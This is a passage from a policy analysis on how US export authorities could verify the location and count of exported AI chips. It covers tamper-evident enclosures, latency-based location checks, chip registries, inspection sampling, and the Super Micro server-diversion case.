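Attestation therefore depends on who has custody of the chip. BIS can trust a chip's signature only while nobody has copied the key, and in practice the operator decides who gets near the chip. The operator can make the signature more reliable by keeping attackers out, but a dishonest operator also has a better chance than anyone else to attack the key.

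A tamper-evident enclosure, which is a sealed case around the chip or its security hardware that shows if anyone has opened it, would weaken this dependence. Ansari argues that governments should aim for this standard, comparable to the one in nuclear inspections, rather than try to build hardware that nobody can break into. An inspector who found a broken seal would stop relying on that chip's replies and ask the operator what had happened. This would work only if an attacker could not open the seal and restore it unnoticed.

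A passive seal helps only if someone other than the operator inspects it. An enclosure could instead erase the attestation key when it detects an intrusion, so that the chip fails its next remote check. Scher and Thiergart describe placing a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one form of this in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

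Progress may be slower than that. In April 2026, Ansari still classed a related design as needing research and development. In that design, an enclosed processor measures how much a chip computes. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another four years to become widespread. Putting the security functions in one enclosed processor makes them easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much routing all of the AI chip's traffic through that processor would slow the chip.

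Manufacturers sell hardware with strong physical protection when customers ask for it. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for security-critical systems, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Versal chips are not the large processors used in AI data centers. Extending such protection to an AI server would complicate repairs, because technicians regularly need to open the machine. Sealing only the AI chip would make repairs easier but leave the main processor exposed.

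Enclosures would also produce false alarms. A chip whose key had been wiped and one that had failed would look the same from a distance, so the operator would have to return the unit or let an inspector examine it.

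## How closely can signal delays place a chip?

A chip's signature is valid wherever the chip is, but the time its reply takes to arrive depends partly on how far the reply has to travel. Location verification relies on a landmark server to measure that delay.

Satellite positioning is far more precise than measuring signal delays, but it is poorly suited to verifying a chip's location. GPS signals rarely penetrate a data center, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites researchers who built a working GPS spoofer for about $200. A short delay is much harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

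### From milliseconds to kilometers

The signal goes from the landmark to the chip and back, and the chip needs some time to process the message. This gives an upper limit:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fiber. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance if the signal went through ordinary fiber, or 150 km if it traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Half the round-trip time gives an upper limit on the distance even if the outward and return trips take different times, because neither trip can be shorter than the straight line between the two machines.

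Suppose a landmark in Abu Dhabi times a chip at a data center nearby. The round trip takes 2.4 ms, and the chip needs at least 0.4 ms of that to process the message. The signal was therefore traveling for at most 2.0 ms, so the chip is within 200 km of the landmark at fiber speed, or within 300 km at the speed of light. China is more than 2,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so either limit rules it out. Apart from a few small islands, Iran begins about 230 km away, which is beyond the 200 km limit but within the 300 km one. Ruling out the Iranian mainland at either speed would require a round-trip travel time, excluding processing, of no more than about 1.5 ms.

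The choice of speed matters because a radio or laser link can be faster than fiber. Using the speed of light in a vacuum is safe against any link, but it makes it harder to clear chips that are where they should be. After trying real internet delays, IAPS thought that a test at that speed might fail to clear more than half of those chips.

One of its examples uses a landmark in Osaka and a chip in Tokyo. The signal takes 4.665 ms one way, so at fiber speed the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. At the speed of light, the limit is about 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai. If a reseller moves the chip to Shanghai, the delay rises to 24.24 ms and the fiber-speed limit to 4,848 km. That range includes both Shanghai and Tokyo, so the slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved and only gives an investigator a reason to look further.

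Replies are often slow for innocent reasons, since internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, less than half the maximum distance that the delay implies. In data that IAPS cites, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

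An undated implementation plan with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to reduce this noise. Each landmark times the chip about 20 times and keeps the shortest result, because congestion can only add delay. The landmarks also time one another, and since their locations are known, these measurements show how far signals in the region normally travel in a given time. The plan sets the distance limit so that about 95% of these measurements fall within it. This gives smaller circles than the physical limit does, but about one measurement in twenty would fall outside them in normal conditions, so the plan recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious results persist for hours or days.

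### Time spent inside the chip

Processing time can distort the calculation if it is long or variable. Suppose a chip takes anywhere from 5 to 15 ms to sign a reply. The landmark can safely subtract only 5 ms, the least the chip could have needed. If the chip actually took 15 ms, the landmark counts the other 10 ms as travel time, which adds 1,000 km to the limit. Subtracting the average of 10 ms would be worse. If the chip signed in 5 ms, the landmark would subtract 5 ms of real travel time, and the chip could be 500 km outside the calculated circle.

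Repeating the test helps, because some replies will come close to the minimum. A better solution is to take the signature off the clock. Cryptographers call this approach distance bounding, and one version works as follows:

1. Before the timing starts, the chip picks a random secret and sends the landmark a signed fingerprint of it. The chip can't change the secret later without the landmark noticing.
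2. The landmark sends a new random number and starts its clock.
3. The chip combines the number with its secret in one very simple operation and replies immediately. The landmark stops its clock.
4. The chip then reveals the secret and signs a record of the whole exchange. The landmark checks that everything matches.

The chip can't prepare its reply in advance, because the reply depends on the number in step 2. The signature in step 4 can take any amount of time, because only the simple operation in step 3 counts toward the delay. Suitable hardware could perform that operation in microseconds.

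This design works only if the secret stays inside the AI chip. The server's main processor usually handles the chip's network traffic. If that processor could learn the secret, a server left at the approved site could answer quickly for a chip that had been moved. The implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore says that the main processor should only relay the chip's signed messages and never be able to produce them. The H100 attestation described in the previous section has no separate fast reply, so distance bounding would need at least new firmware.

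### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

According to Transformer, the H100 prototype that Avellar and Grunewald mention used rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, so it did not need a specially built network. Industry groups have questioned whether location verification is feasible. The prototype addresses the most basic version of that doubt, but the demonstration did not test it against an operator trying to cheat.

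*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a test of how well timing can tell one place from another. The researchers timed a cloud server from public measurement points, 169 of which responded. The timings were consistent with the server's true site and ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world. One measurement point reported a reply too fast to be physically possible from its registered location. That location was presumably wrong, and the researchers discarded the point because its timing was inconsistent with the rest.

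Nvidia has the most widely used system, a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service became generally available in May 2026 and now covers more than 100,000 chips. The customer installs a small program, an agent, on its servers. According to TechSpot, the agent sends data on temperature, power, faults and firmware to Nvidia's cloud, and a dashboard there shows where the customer's chips are. The agent's code is public, so customers can check what it collects.

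Fleet Intelligence grew out of fleet maintenance. The service checks a chip's identity and firmware daily or on request. Nvidia explained how these checks work in its May announcement, but not how the service establishes location. Avellar and Grunewald say Nvidia's location technology uses communication delays to servers Nvidia runs. If so, the method resembles the one above, but outsiders can't judge its accuracy until Nvidia publishes its error rates and how much time it subtracts for processing.

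Fleet Intelligence can monitor the health of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, but it supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. TechInformed, citing a December 2025 Reuters report, wrote that Nvidia planned to offer the location feature on Blackwell first and was exploring options for older hardware.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. According to Martin, the requirement doesn't cover US companies, so a large US cloud firm running a data center in the Gulf could decline to take part. Focusing on the riskiest customers is reasonable, but it means the most trusted operators would provide the least evidence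 from their chips.

### What a network would cost

Published cost estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because they assume different numbers of landmarks. In 2024 IAPS thought several dozen landmark servers would be enough worldwide. It estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called these figures "extremely tentative". The whole system would then cost less than $1 million over several years.

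The later figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. Renting capacity from existing cloud companies, as the H100 prototype did, could lower the cost, as could a country-by-country approach. Chips in South America or Western Europe are so far from China that a few landmarks can show they aren't there, so most of the extra servers would go to places such as Southeast Asia.

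In its September 2026 assessment, CSET compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It preferred timing checks to GPS-style tracking, inventory software, video inspections and mailing chips back for examination. It described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and found that timing checks would be cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows.

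CSET concludes that the shortcomings of location verification limit its "effectiveness and ultimate net value". Inspectors would have to follow up leads in person, which would add to the cost of the servers. CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, because otherwise some owners would fail to report. A trusted operator that keeps its chips for their whole working life largely avoids the resale problem, so location verification is easier to run for its chips than for most others.

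Timing checks also can't start until the chips are installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the checks would miss any diversion during shipping or storage. For those stages, BIS would still need the carrier's records and the operator's receiving report.

### Relays, fast lines and compromised landmarks

Someone who wants to hide a chip's location can easily add delay, such as by sending its traffic on a detour. In one experiment that IAPS cites, added delays shifted a machine's estimated location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. This works against systems that calculate a chip's most likely position, but not against a fixed time limit, because a chip that replies late fails the test. *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems* states the general principle that a machine can appear farther from the server timing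 it than it really is, but not closer.

A relay doesn't get around the limit either. Suppose smugglers have moved a chip from Abu Dhabi to Shanghai, about 6,500 km away, and left a computer at the old site to forward the landmark's messages. The signal has to go to Shanghai and back, which takes more than 40 ms even at the speed of light, compared with the 2.4 ms allowed in the earlier example. Relays are a real danger only over short distances, or if the smugglers have copied the chip's key so the computer at the old site can answer by itself.

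Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by small physical differences in their hardware instead of by keys, which can be copied. In small tests, the method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy. It would have to work across many thousands of chips, and keep working as they age, before BIS could rely on it.

A fast private line can make a chip seem closer than it would over the public internet. Many companies rent "dark fiber", spare optical cable that carries only the renter's traffic. IAPS estimates that a line between the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and Gdansk in Poland, roughly 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is affordable for anyone hiding a large cluster. A private line makes statistical limits unreliable, since they are based on ordinary traffic, but it can't carry signals faster than light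 travels in fiber. Where a few hundred kilometers matter, BIS should use one of the physical limits and place landmarks close enough for chips at their declared locations to meet it.

An attacker could also take control of a landmark and make it report a false delay. IAPS cites research in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) combines signed measurements from many landmarks in a way that tolerates false reports from a large share of them. The simplest protection is to require consistent results from several landmarks, in different buildings and under different owners, before clearing a chip. This requirement matters most for fixed time limits, where a single false report of a fast reply could otherwise clear a chip anywhere in the world.

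An attacker can also set up a fake landmark if the chip does the timing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus explains that someone running a private data center could imitate Google's servers, so that the chip wrongly calculates that it is 5 ms from one of them. He proposes that the servers prove their identity cryptographically. Having the landmark do the timing also helps, because the chip's owner controls everything around the chip, including any clock it relies on.

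### A known site run by a US company

Most research on location verification is about detecting whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country. BIS already knows the address of a US cloud company's data center in Abu Dhabi, and a chip registry would list the chips that belong there. BIS needs to know whether those chips are still inside.

If a chip replies to a city-level check within 2.4 ms and nobody has copied its key, the chip isn't in China, whatever the operator has listed in its inventory. That is much of what a government mainly worried about smuggling to China wants to know.

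But a local partner could move 500 chips to another company's data center 5 km away, where Chinese customers can rent them. The license may well forbid this, but the chips could still pass the location check. The extra distance adds only 0.05 ms to the round trip, an eighth of the processing time in the example, and ordinary network variation could hide it.

Adding landmarks improves accuracy only up to a point. The implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites two studies that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km, one in Europe with 80 landmarks and one in the United States with 450. The best recent methods that IAPS found had a median error of less than 10 km, given very good landmark coverage. An error of even 10 km is too large to distinguish the operator's data center from one in the next industrial park.

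### A landmark inside the data center

A landmark in the same hall as the chips would avoid the public internet. Suppose it uses the fast exchange described above and the round trip takes 30 microseconds, of which the chip needs at least 20. The remaining 10 microseconds allow a distance of 1 km at fiber speed, or 1.5 km at the speed of light. This limit would reveal the move to the data center 5 km away, but not a move across the street. To reduce the fiber limit to 200 m, the landmark would have to account for all but 2 microseconds of the round trip. Ordinary signing would make this impossible, because a millisecond of variation in signing time adds 100 km of uncertainty at fiber speed.

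An internal landmark also has to stay where it is. If the operator can move it to another building along with the chips, the chips will still be close to it and pass every test. An inspector could fix the landmark to the building in a tamper-evident case, record its identity and check the seal on later visits. Outside landmarks could also measure the signal delay to it, which would detect a move to another country but not one across town.

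The implementation plan suggests adding an antenna at sites near a sensitive border to receive signed signals from Galileo, the European satellite system. A similar antenna could help confirm an internal landmark's position. IAPS warns that attackers might be able to record and replay even protected satellite signals, so the seal would still be the main protection against moving the landmark.

Neighboring machines could also keep pinging each other, a system that Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida, a co-founder of the chip-security company Caspia Technologies, described to Semiconductor Engineering. To move one machine unnoticed, someone would have to move the whole group. The pings show only that the machines are together, but including a sealed landmark in the group would tie the others to the building.

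Inexpensive servers are enough for all of this. At IAPS's 2024 prices, an internal landmark would cost at most $9,500 in its first year. Sending someone to install and seal it, and later to examine the seal, would probably cost more. The expense seems easy to justify for a site with tens of thousands of chips, but an occasional inspection might be better value for a small one.

### Who should run the landmarks

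Large US cloud companies are obvious places to rent landmark servers because they have data centers and fast connections around the world, but they are also the most likely trusted operators. If Google held the exported chips and the landmarks ran in Google's cloud, as they did in the H100 prototype, Google would supply both the chips' replies and the machines that timed them. A manager helping to divert chips might not have access to those machines, but BIS would be relying on Google's internal controls to prevent that access.

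Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip manufacturers set up the landmarks. This works reasonably well when Nvidia makes the chips and another company operates them, but it fails when the operator uses chips it designed, because the manufacturer and the operator are then the same company. CSET's proposal of a third party certified by BIS covers both cases. The third party could rent servers from telecom companies and from the operator's competitors, and no single company should host enough of them to decide the result.

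CSET also suggests a trial period in which each responsible company uses whichever form of location verification it prefers. This is a sensible way to find out what works, but if the operator is the responsible company, the results would be little more than another statement from the operator.

The operator's network can also make a truthfully reported site look too far away. Big cloud companies carry traffic between their data centers on private lines, which can send a signal on a long detour before it reaches the public internet. The implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore recommends putting landmarks in data centers with direct connections to the chip user's internet provider. For a large site, BIS could also require one line to the internal landmark from a telecom company the operator doesn't own.

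The operator also controls the firewall, which would normally block messages from an unknown server. The operator has to let the landmarks' messages through, and could block them again when a check was inconvenient. Having the third party start the checks at random times would be safer than having the operator start them, because nobody at the site could then bring chips back for a scheduled test.

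## How can chips be counted without relying on the operator's inventory?

Nuclear Engineering International describes how international nuclear inspectors count a plant's fuel assemblies and containers themselves, then compare the result with the state's declaration and the operator's records to see whether anything is missing. BIS could do much the same with AI chips. Unlike nuclear inspectors, it could do most of the counting remotely, because a working chip can identify itself over a network.

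### Three lists

The count compares three lists:

- **Shipping list:** the chips that the manufacturer has made and exported.
- **Site list:** the chips registered to a particular data center.
- **Reply list:** the chips that answer when a landmark server challenges them.

The shipping list and the site lists together make up the chip registry. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) proposed that sellers register each sale with BIS under the unique number a chip receives at manufacture, and report any resale, loss or destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would register chips at the factory and log every later transfer. This is better for counting, because a chip that disappeared before its first sale would otherwise never be listed. BIS has no such registry yet, and a bill in Congress would make one optional.

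Suppose the shipping list shows 101,000 chips sent to a US cloud company's data center in Abu Dhabi, the site list has 100,000, and 99,300 of those reply. Each mismatch has several possible explanations.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips shipped but on no site list | They are in transit or storage | Someone diverted them before delivery |
| 700 chips on the site list but silent | They are broken, switched off or away for repair | Someone has removed them |
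| A chip replies from the wrong site | The operator moved it and forgot to report it | The operator moved it without permission |
| An inspector finds a chip that is on no list | It left the factory before the registry began | The operator bought it from a smuggler |

The comparison doesn't depend on the operator's inventory, though the inventory can help explain a mismatch. To keep the comparison independent, BIS shouldn't let the operator edit the site list on its own. If the operator reports sending 500 chips to its data center in Frankfurt, BIS should change their entries only after those chips have replied from Frankfurt.

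Registration at manufacture would miss the chips already abroad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census of existing chips based on chipmakers' records and any government registries, but acknowledges that some would remain unaccounted for. The shipping list also has to come from someone other than the operator, which is a problem when a cloud company designs the chips it operates. Scher and Thiergart mention monitoring chip fabrication plants as one way to establish chips' initial locations, which would give BIS a count independent of the company.

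### Challenging every chip at once

Each chip signs a different random number with its own key, so 99,300 valid replies must come from 99,300 different keys and, unless someone has copied a key, 99,300 different chips. Asking the site to report its total would not give this assurance, because one computer could answer for all the chips.

The challenges also need to go out at nearly the same time. If the server took a week to challenge every chip, its count could include chips that were at the site for only part of the week. An operator that had lent 2,000 chips to a neighboring data center could bring back each batch just before it was challenged. Challenging all 100,000 chips within one minute, at about 1,700 a second, would leave no time for that. Each reply must also be fast enough to pass the location check, or the count would include chips that had left the site. Sending so many challenges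 at once could slow some replies, so the server should promptly retest any chip whose reply arrives late.

The result means that at least 99,300 registered chips are present, so no more than 700 are missing. This minimum is more useful than a maximum to a government worried about chips leaving the site.

The count doesn't include unregistered chips. The operator could be running another 20,000 in the next hall, and the server would never challenge them because they aren't on its list. To find them, an inspector has to choose racks on the floor and check whether their chips are in the registry.

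### How many chips to check by hand

Remote counting can't show what has happened to a chip that doesn't respond, and it fails if someone has copied keys. Inspectors therefore still need to examine some chips physically, but they can check a random sample.

If a share *f* of the chips is missing, one randomly chosen chip will be present with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that all *n* chips in a sample are present is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so:

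chance of catching at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At a site with 100,000 chips, 299 checks give a 95% chance of detection if 1,000 chips (1%) are missing. If only 100 (0.1%) are missing, the formula gives about 2,995 checks for the same chance. This slightly overstates the number needed because the formula allows the same chip to be picked twice. Without repeats, about 2,950 checks are enough.

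The necessary sample size depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. Sampling therefore requires checking a much larger fraction of the chips at one site than of a whole country's exports. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) used an equivalent formula to plan inspections of all exported chips, then about 1 million. It found that checking one chip in 2,000 each year would give 90% confidence of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips within any six months. At the Abu Dhabi site, the same rate means 50 checks a year, which would have only a 39% chance of revealing that 1,000 chips were gone and a 5% chance if 100 were gone. CNAS also suggested checking trusted cloud companies less often than others. That is sensible if BIS mainly wants to detect large-scale smuggling worldwide, but it would provide little evidence about the trusted operators.

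Site visits are also scarce. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. That is 840 inspections a year per million chips, while BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products. He proposes that importers hire accredited private auditors, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase value.

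The formula holds only if the operator can't predict the sample and every check is conclusive. If a smuggler could fool the inspector half the time, catching a 1% loss with 95% probability would take about 598 checks instead of 299.

### Silent chips at an honest site

Chips fail often in large data centers. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, by Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026), describes failures as a daily certainty in fleets of more than 10,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that an H100 fails about once every 50,000 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would have about two failures an hour.

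Most of these failures are temporary. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 0.45% replacement rate, analyzed error logs covering 11.7 million chip-hours. It estimated that the servers were available 99.3% to 99.4% of the time, on the cautious assumption that every serious error interrupted a server. The recorded downtime works out to about 0.2%. At the Abu Dhabi site, roughly 200 to 700 chips would therefore be silent at any moment without any wrongdoing. They would often go silent in groups, because servers in the study held four or eight chips each.

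Repeating the count separates most of these chips from missing ones. The average interruption lasted about an hour on A100 servers and just over two hours on H100 servers, though one lasted 19 hours. If 0.7% of chips were down at random during each count, about five out of 100,000 would fail to respond in two counts several days apart, and probably none in three. Real failures are less random, since a faulty chip tends to fail again, but the list of unresponsive chips would still shrink quickly. A chip that had been moved to Shenzhen would fail to respond every time. As with location checks, the counts must be unannounced.

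The remote count also greatly reduces the number of physical checks needed. Suppose 1,000 chips have been stolen and another 700 are down for ordinary reasons. An inspector who samples the whole site needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding a theft, but one who samples only the 1,700 chips that don't respond needs four. If 100 chips were stolen instead, the inspector would need about 23 checks rather than 2,950. In most cases the operator can easily clear itself by showing the inspector the broken chip, which is still in the building.

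This shortcut fails if the thieves copied the stolen chips' keys and left a computer behind to reply for the chips. Those chips would be among the 99,300 that appeared to reply, so some of the sample should always come from that group.

### Repairs and returned parts

A chip that has gone for repair can't be shown to an inspector. A site this size can expect about 450 replacements a year, or about nine a week. But Cui and colleagues recorded only six replacements, four A100s and two H100s, so the true annual rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.2% to about 1%, or roughly 170 to 980 replacements a year at this site.

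There are other reasons not to treat 0.45% as a standard. The chips in the study were busy only about half the time, and a training cluster that runs them harder might wear them out faster. The six replacements also exclude those made before the system went into regular service, when errors were about ten times as frequent, so a new data center would probably replace more chips in its first months.

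The expected failure rate greatly affects how many stolen chips a thief could hide. In 2023, before anyone had published failure data for export-controlled chips, CNAS guessed that about 5% would fail each year. If BIS expected 5,000 failures annually at this site and only 450 occurred, an employee could report thousands of working chips as broken without arousing suspicion. BIS should ask manufacturers for return rates from many operators, then compare each site with others using the same chips. It should also look at totals over several months, because with an average of nine swaps a week, chance alone would produce a week with 15 or more once or twice a year.

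Even a good estimate of the normal rate can't show whether a particular chip was really broken. Returned parts can, if BIS and the manufacturer handle them as follows:

1. The operator reports the failed chip's identity and fault. BIS marks its registry entry as awaiting return.
2. The manufacturer ships a replacement, which joins the site list once it has replied from the site.
3. The manufacturer receives the failed chip, checks its identity and tells BIS.
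4. Only then does BIS close the old entry.

If returns took four weeks, about 35 entries would be open at any time. An employee who reported a working chip as broken and sold it would leave an entry that never closed. If an operator prefers to destroy failed parts on site, an outside witness could first confirm each part's identity.

A failed chip may be unable to sign anything. The four A100s in the study were replaced because they wouldn't start up, so the manufacturer would have to identify chips like these from their markings or with its own test equipment. A thief might return a dead chip from elsewhere under a false label, but would need a dead chip for every working chip stolen.

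### Serial numbers, live replies and returned chips

Inspectors can check a sampled chip in three ways.

| Method | Works on a dead chip? | Places the chip in the building? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the serial number on site | Yes | Yes | Labels are easy to fake |
| Getting a signed reply on site | No | Yes | A copied key would pass |
| Asking the operator to send in the chip | Yes | No | It takes hardware out of service |

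Reading serial numbers is quick, but the replica servers in the Super Micro case show how it can fail. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also test whether the equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering. To save travel, an auditor could direct the site's staff by live video, asking them to open particular racks and hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI-generated video could defeat such checks, so video is better suited to following up minor discrepancies than to replacing visits.

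A signed reply obtained on site is stronger evidence. The inspector chooses a chip from the registry, finds its server and sends a challenge from a laptop connected directly to that server. The server should be disconnected from the operator's network, or a machine elsewhere could supply the answer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends randomly timed visits at short notice, with inspectors naming the sample of chips by their identifiers. If the operator learned the sample a week ahead, it would have time to retrieve those chips.

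In the third method, the chips are sent to inspectors. Under the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS picks serial numbers from the registry and gives the holder 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there check the chips for tampering and false labels, then send them back. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock while the chips are away. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because each office would need secure storage and trained staff.

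The deadline is short so that meeting it is fairly good evidence that the chip was already in the country. But a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a well-prepared smuggler might get a single chip back in time. Returning the chip also doesn't show which building it came from. A local partner that had moved it to a data center 5 km away could send it from there.

Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add only slightly to the swaps that data centers already make. That is true at CNAS's rate of one chip in 2,000, which would add 50 returns a year to the Abu Dhabi site's 450 repairs. But 299 returns would increase the number of swaps by two-thirds, and 2,950 would be more than six times the normal number. Returning a chip can also mean returning a processor, since the H100s that Cui and colleagues studied were built into modules with Nvidia's Grace processors.

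Returns therefore make the most sense for small or remote holders that an inspector would rarely visit. For a large site run by a trusted operator, counting the chips remotely and then inspecting those that did not respond would give better evidence with less disruption.

### Between the factory and the rack

Much of the smuggling happens before chips are installed, when they can't yet respond to location checks. Transformer reports that investigations have found it typically occurs in transit along established trade routes. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from the port, and transshipment. A chip could pass through all four stages without being switched on.

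A chip can't verify its location while it is in a crate, but a registry can set a deadline for the first check. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* proposes that buyers verify their chips' location within a month of shipping. If 1,000 chips left the factory on March 1 and none had been verified by April 1, BIS would know which ones to look for and who had last reported having them. Without a shipping list, BIS wouldn't know that any checks were missing. A month is still plenty of time to smuggle a chip into China, so the deadline helps investigators more than it prevents smuggling.

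CNAS also proposes a simpler alternative to a full registry. Companies would notify BIS within a month whenever more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location, if a foreign party or place was involved. The threshold spares small sellers some paperwork, but one "item" can be a server with eight chips. Three shipments of 100 such servers each would carry 2,400 chips without triggering a notice, unless BIS added related shipments together.

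Deadlines would also produce false alarms. Chips can arrive before a new data center has enough electricity to run them, and may then sit in a warehouse for months. BIS could grant an extension after an inspector had opened a random sample of crates, with the sample size set by the same formula as for installed chips. For a delivery of 10,000 chips, just under 300 checks would again give a 95% chance of detecting a shortfall if 1% were missing. If possible, the inspector should power up a few of the chips, since crates, like racks, can hold replicas.

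Somebody also has to be responsible for the chips while they are not reporting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which gives each company a reason to make sure the next one acknowledges receipt. Under that rule, the exporter would remain responsible until the cloud company signed for the delivery. The cloud company would therefore have reason to count the crates before signing and to get the chips running before the deadline.

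## Would chip evidence expose an operator that helps divert chips?

Operator collusion means that the operator, one of its units or its senior staff knowingly helps with diversion or false reporting. This is harder to catch than theft by an outsider because the people who answer the inspector's questions have something to hide. Unusually detailed allegations of insider help concern Super Micro, which builds and sells servers.

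### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of a company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The department does not name the company, but Supermicro confirmed its links to the three men.

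Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers in the company's name. Super Micro shipped the servers to Company-1 by way of Taiwan, and Company-1 had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports such as *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) often give this figure as the value of the technology the men conspired to divert. The Justice Department's statement gives a value for the servers sent to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it was at least $510 million.

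Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious and, as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. Television station KEYT reports that one auditor was off-site enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for while Sun supplied photos and videos of the equipment.

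The equipment in those pictures was fake. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers for inspection, including at a warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025. They prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald recount from the indictment that, during the inspection, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

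Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court when Sun pleaded guilty, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

On December 8, prosecutors announced a new indictment that adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, and alleges that some of the servers were for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) reports that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially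 linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. Super Micro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about February 2025. Prosecutors say Liaw got around it by asking Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

### From a server maker to a cloud company

A server maker hands over its servers when it sells them, so Super Micro's staff needed a plausible buyer and a warehouse full of replicas. A cloud company keeps its chips and rents them out, so insiders there wouldn't need a fake buyer, but they would have to explain empty racks to colleagues in the same building. Replicas would be less convincing in a running data center because they would draw no power and earn no money. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often cloud companies collude.

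This case is more useful as a guide to how insiders defeat checks. The compliance team was worried enough to stop shipments, so the view quoted in Fortune (2026) that the scheme was apparently "not detected by the compliance function" is a little unfair. More senior people wanted the shipments to go ahead and could influence who carried out the audit. A cloud company's compliance team could face the same pressure.

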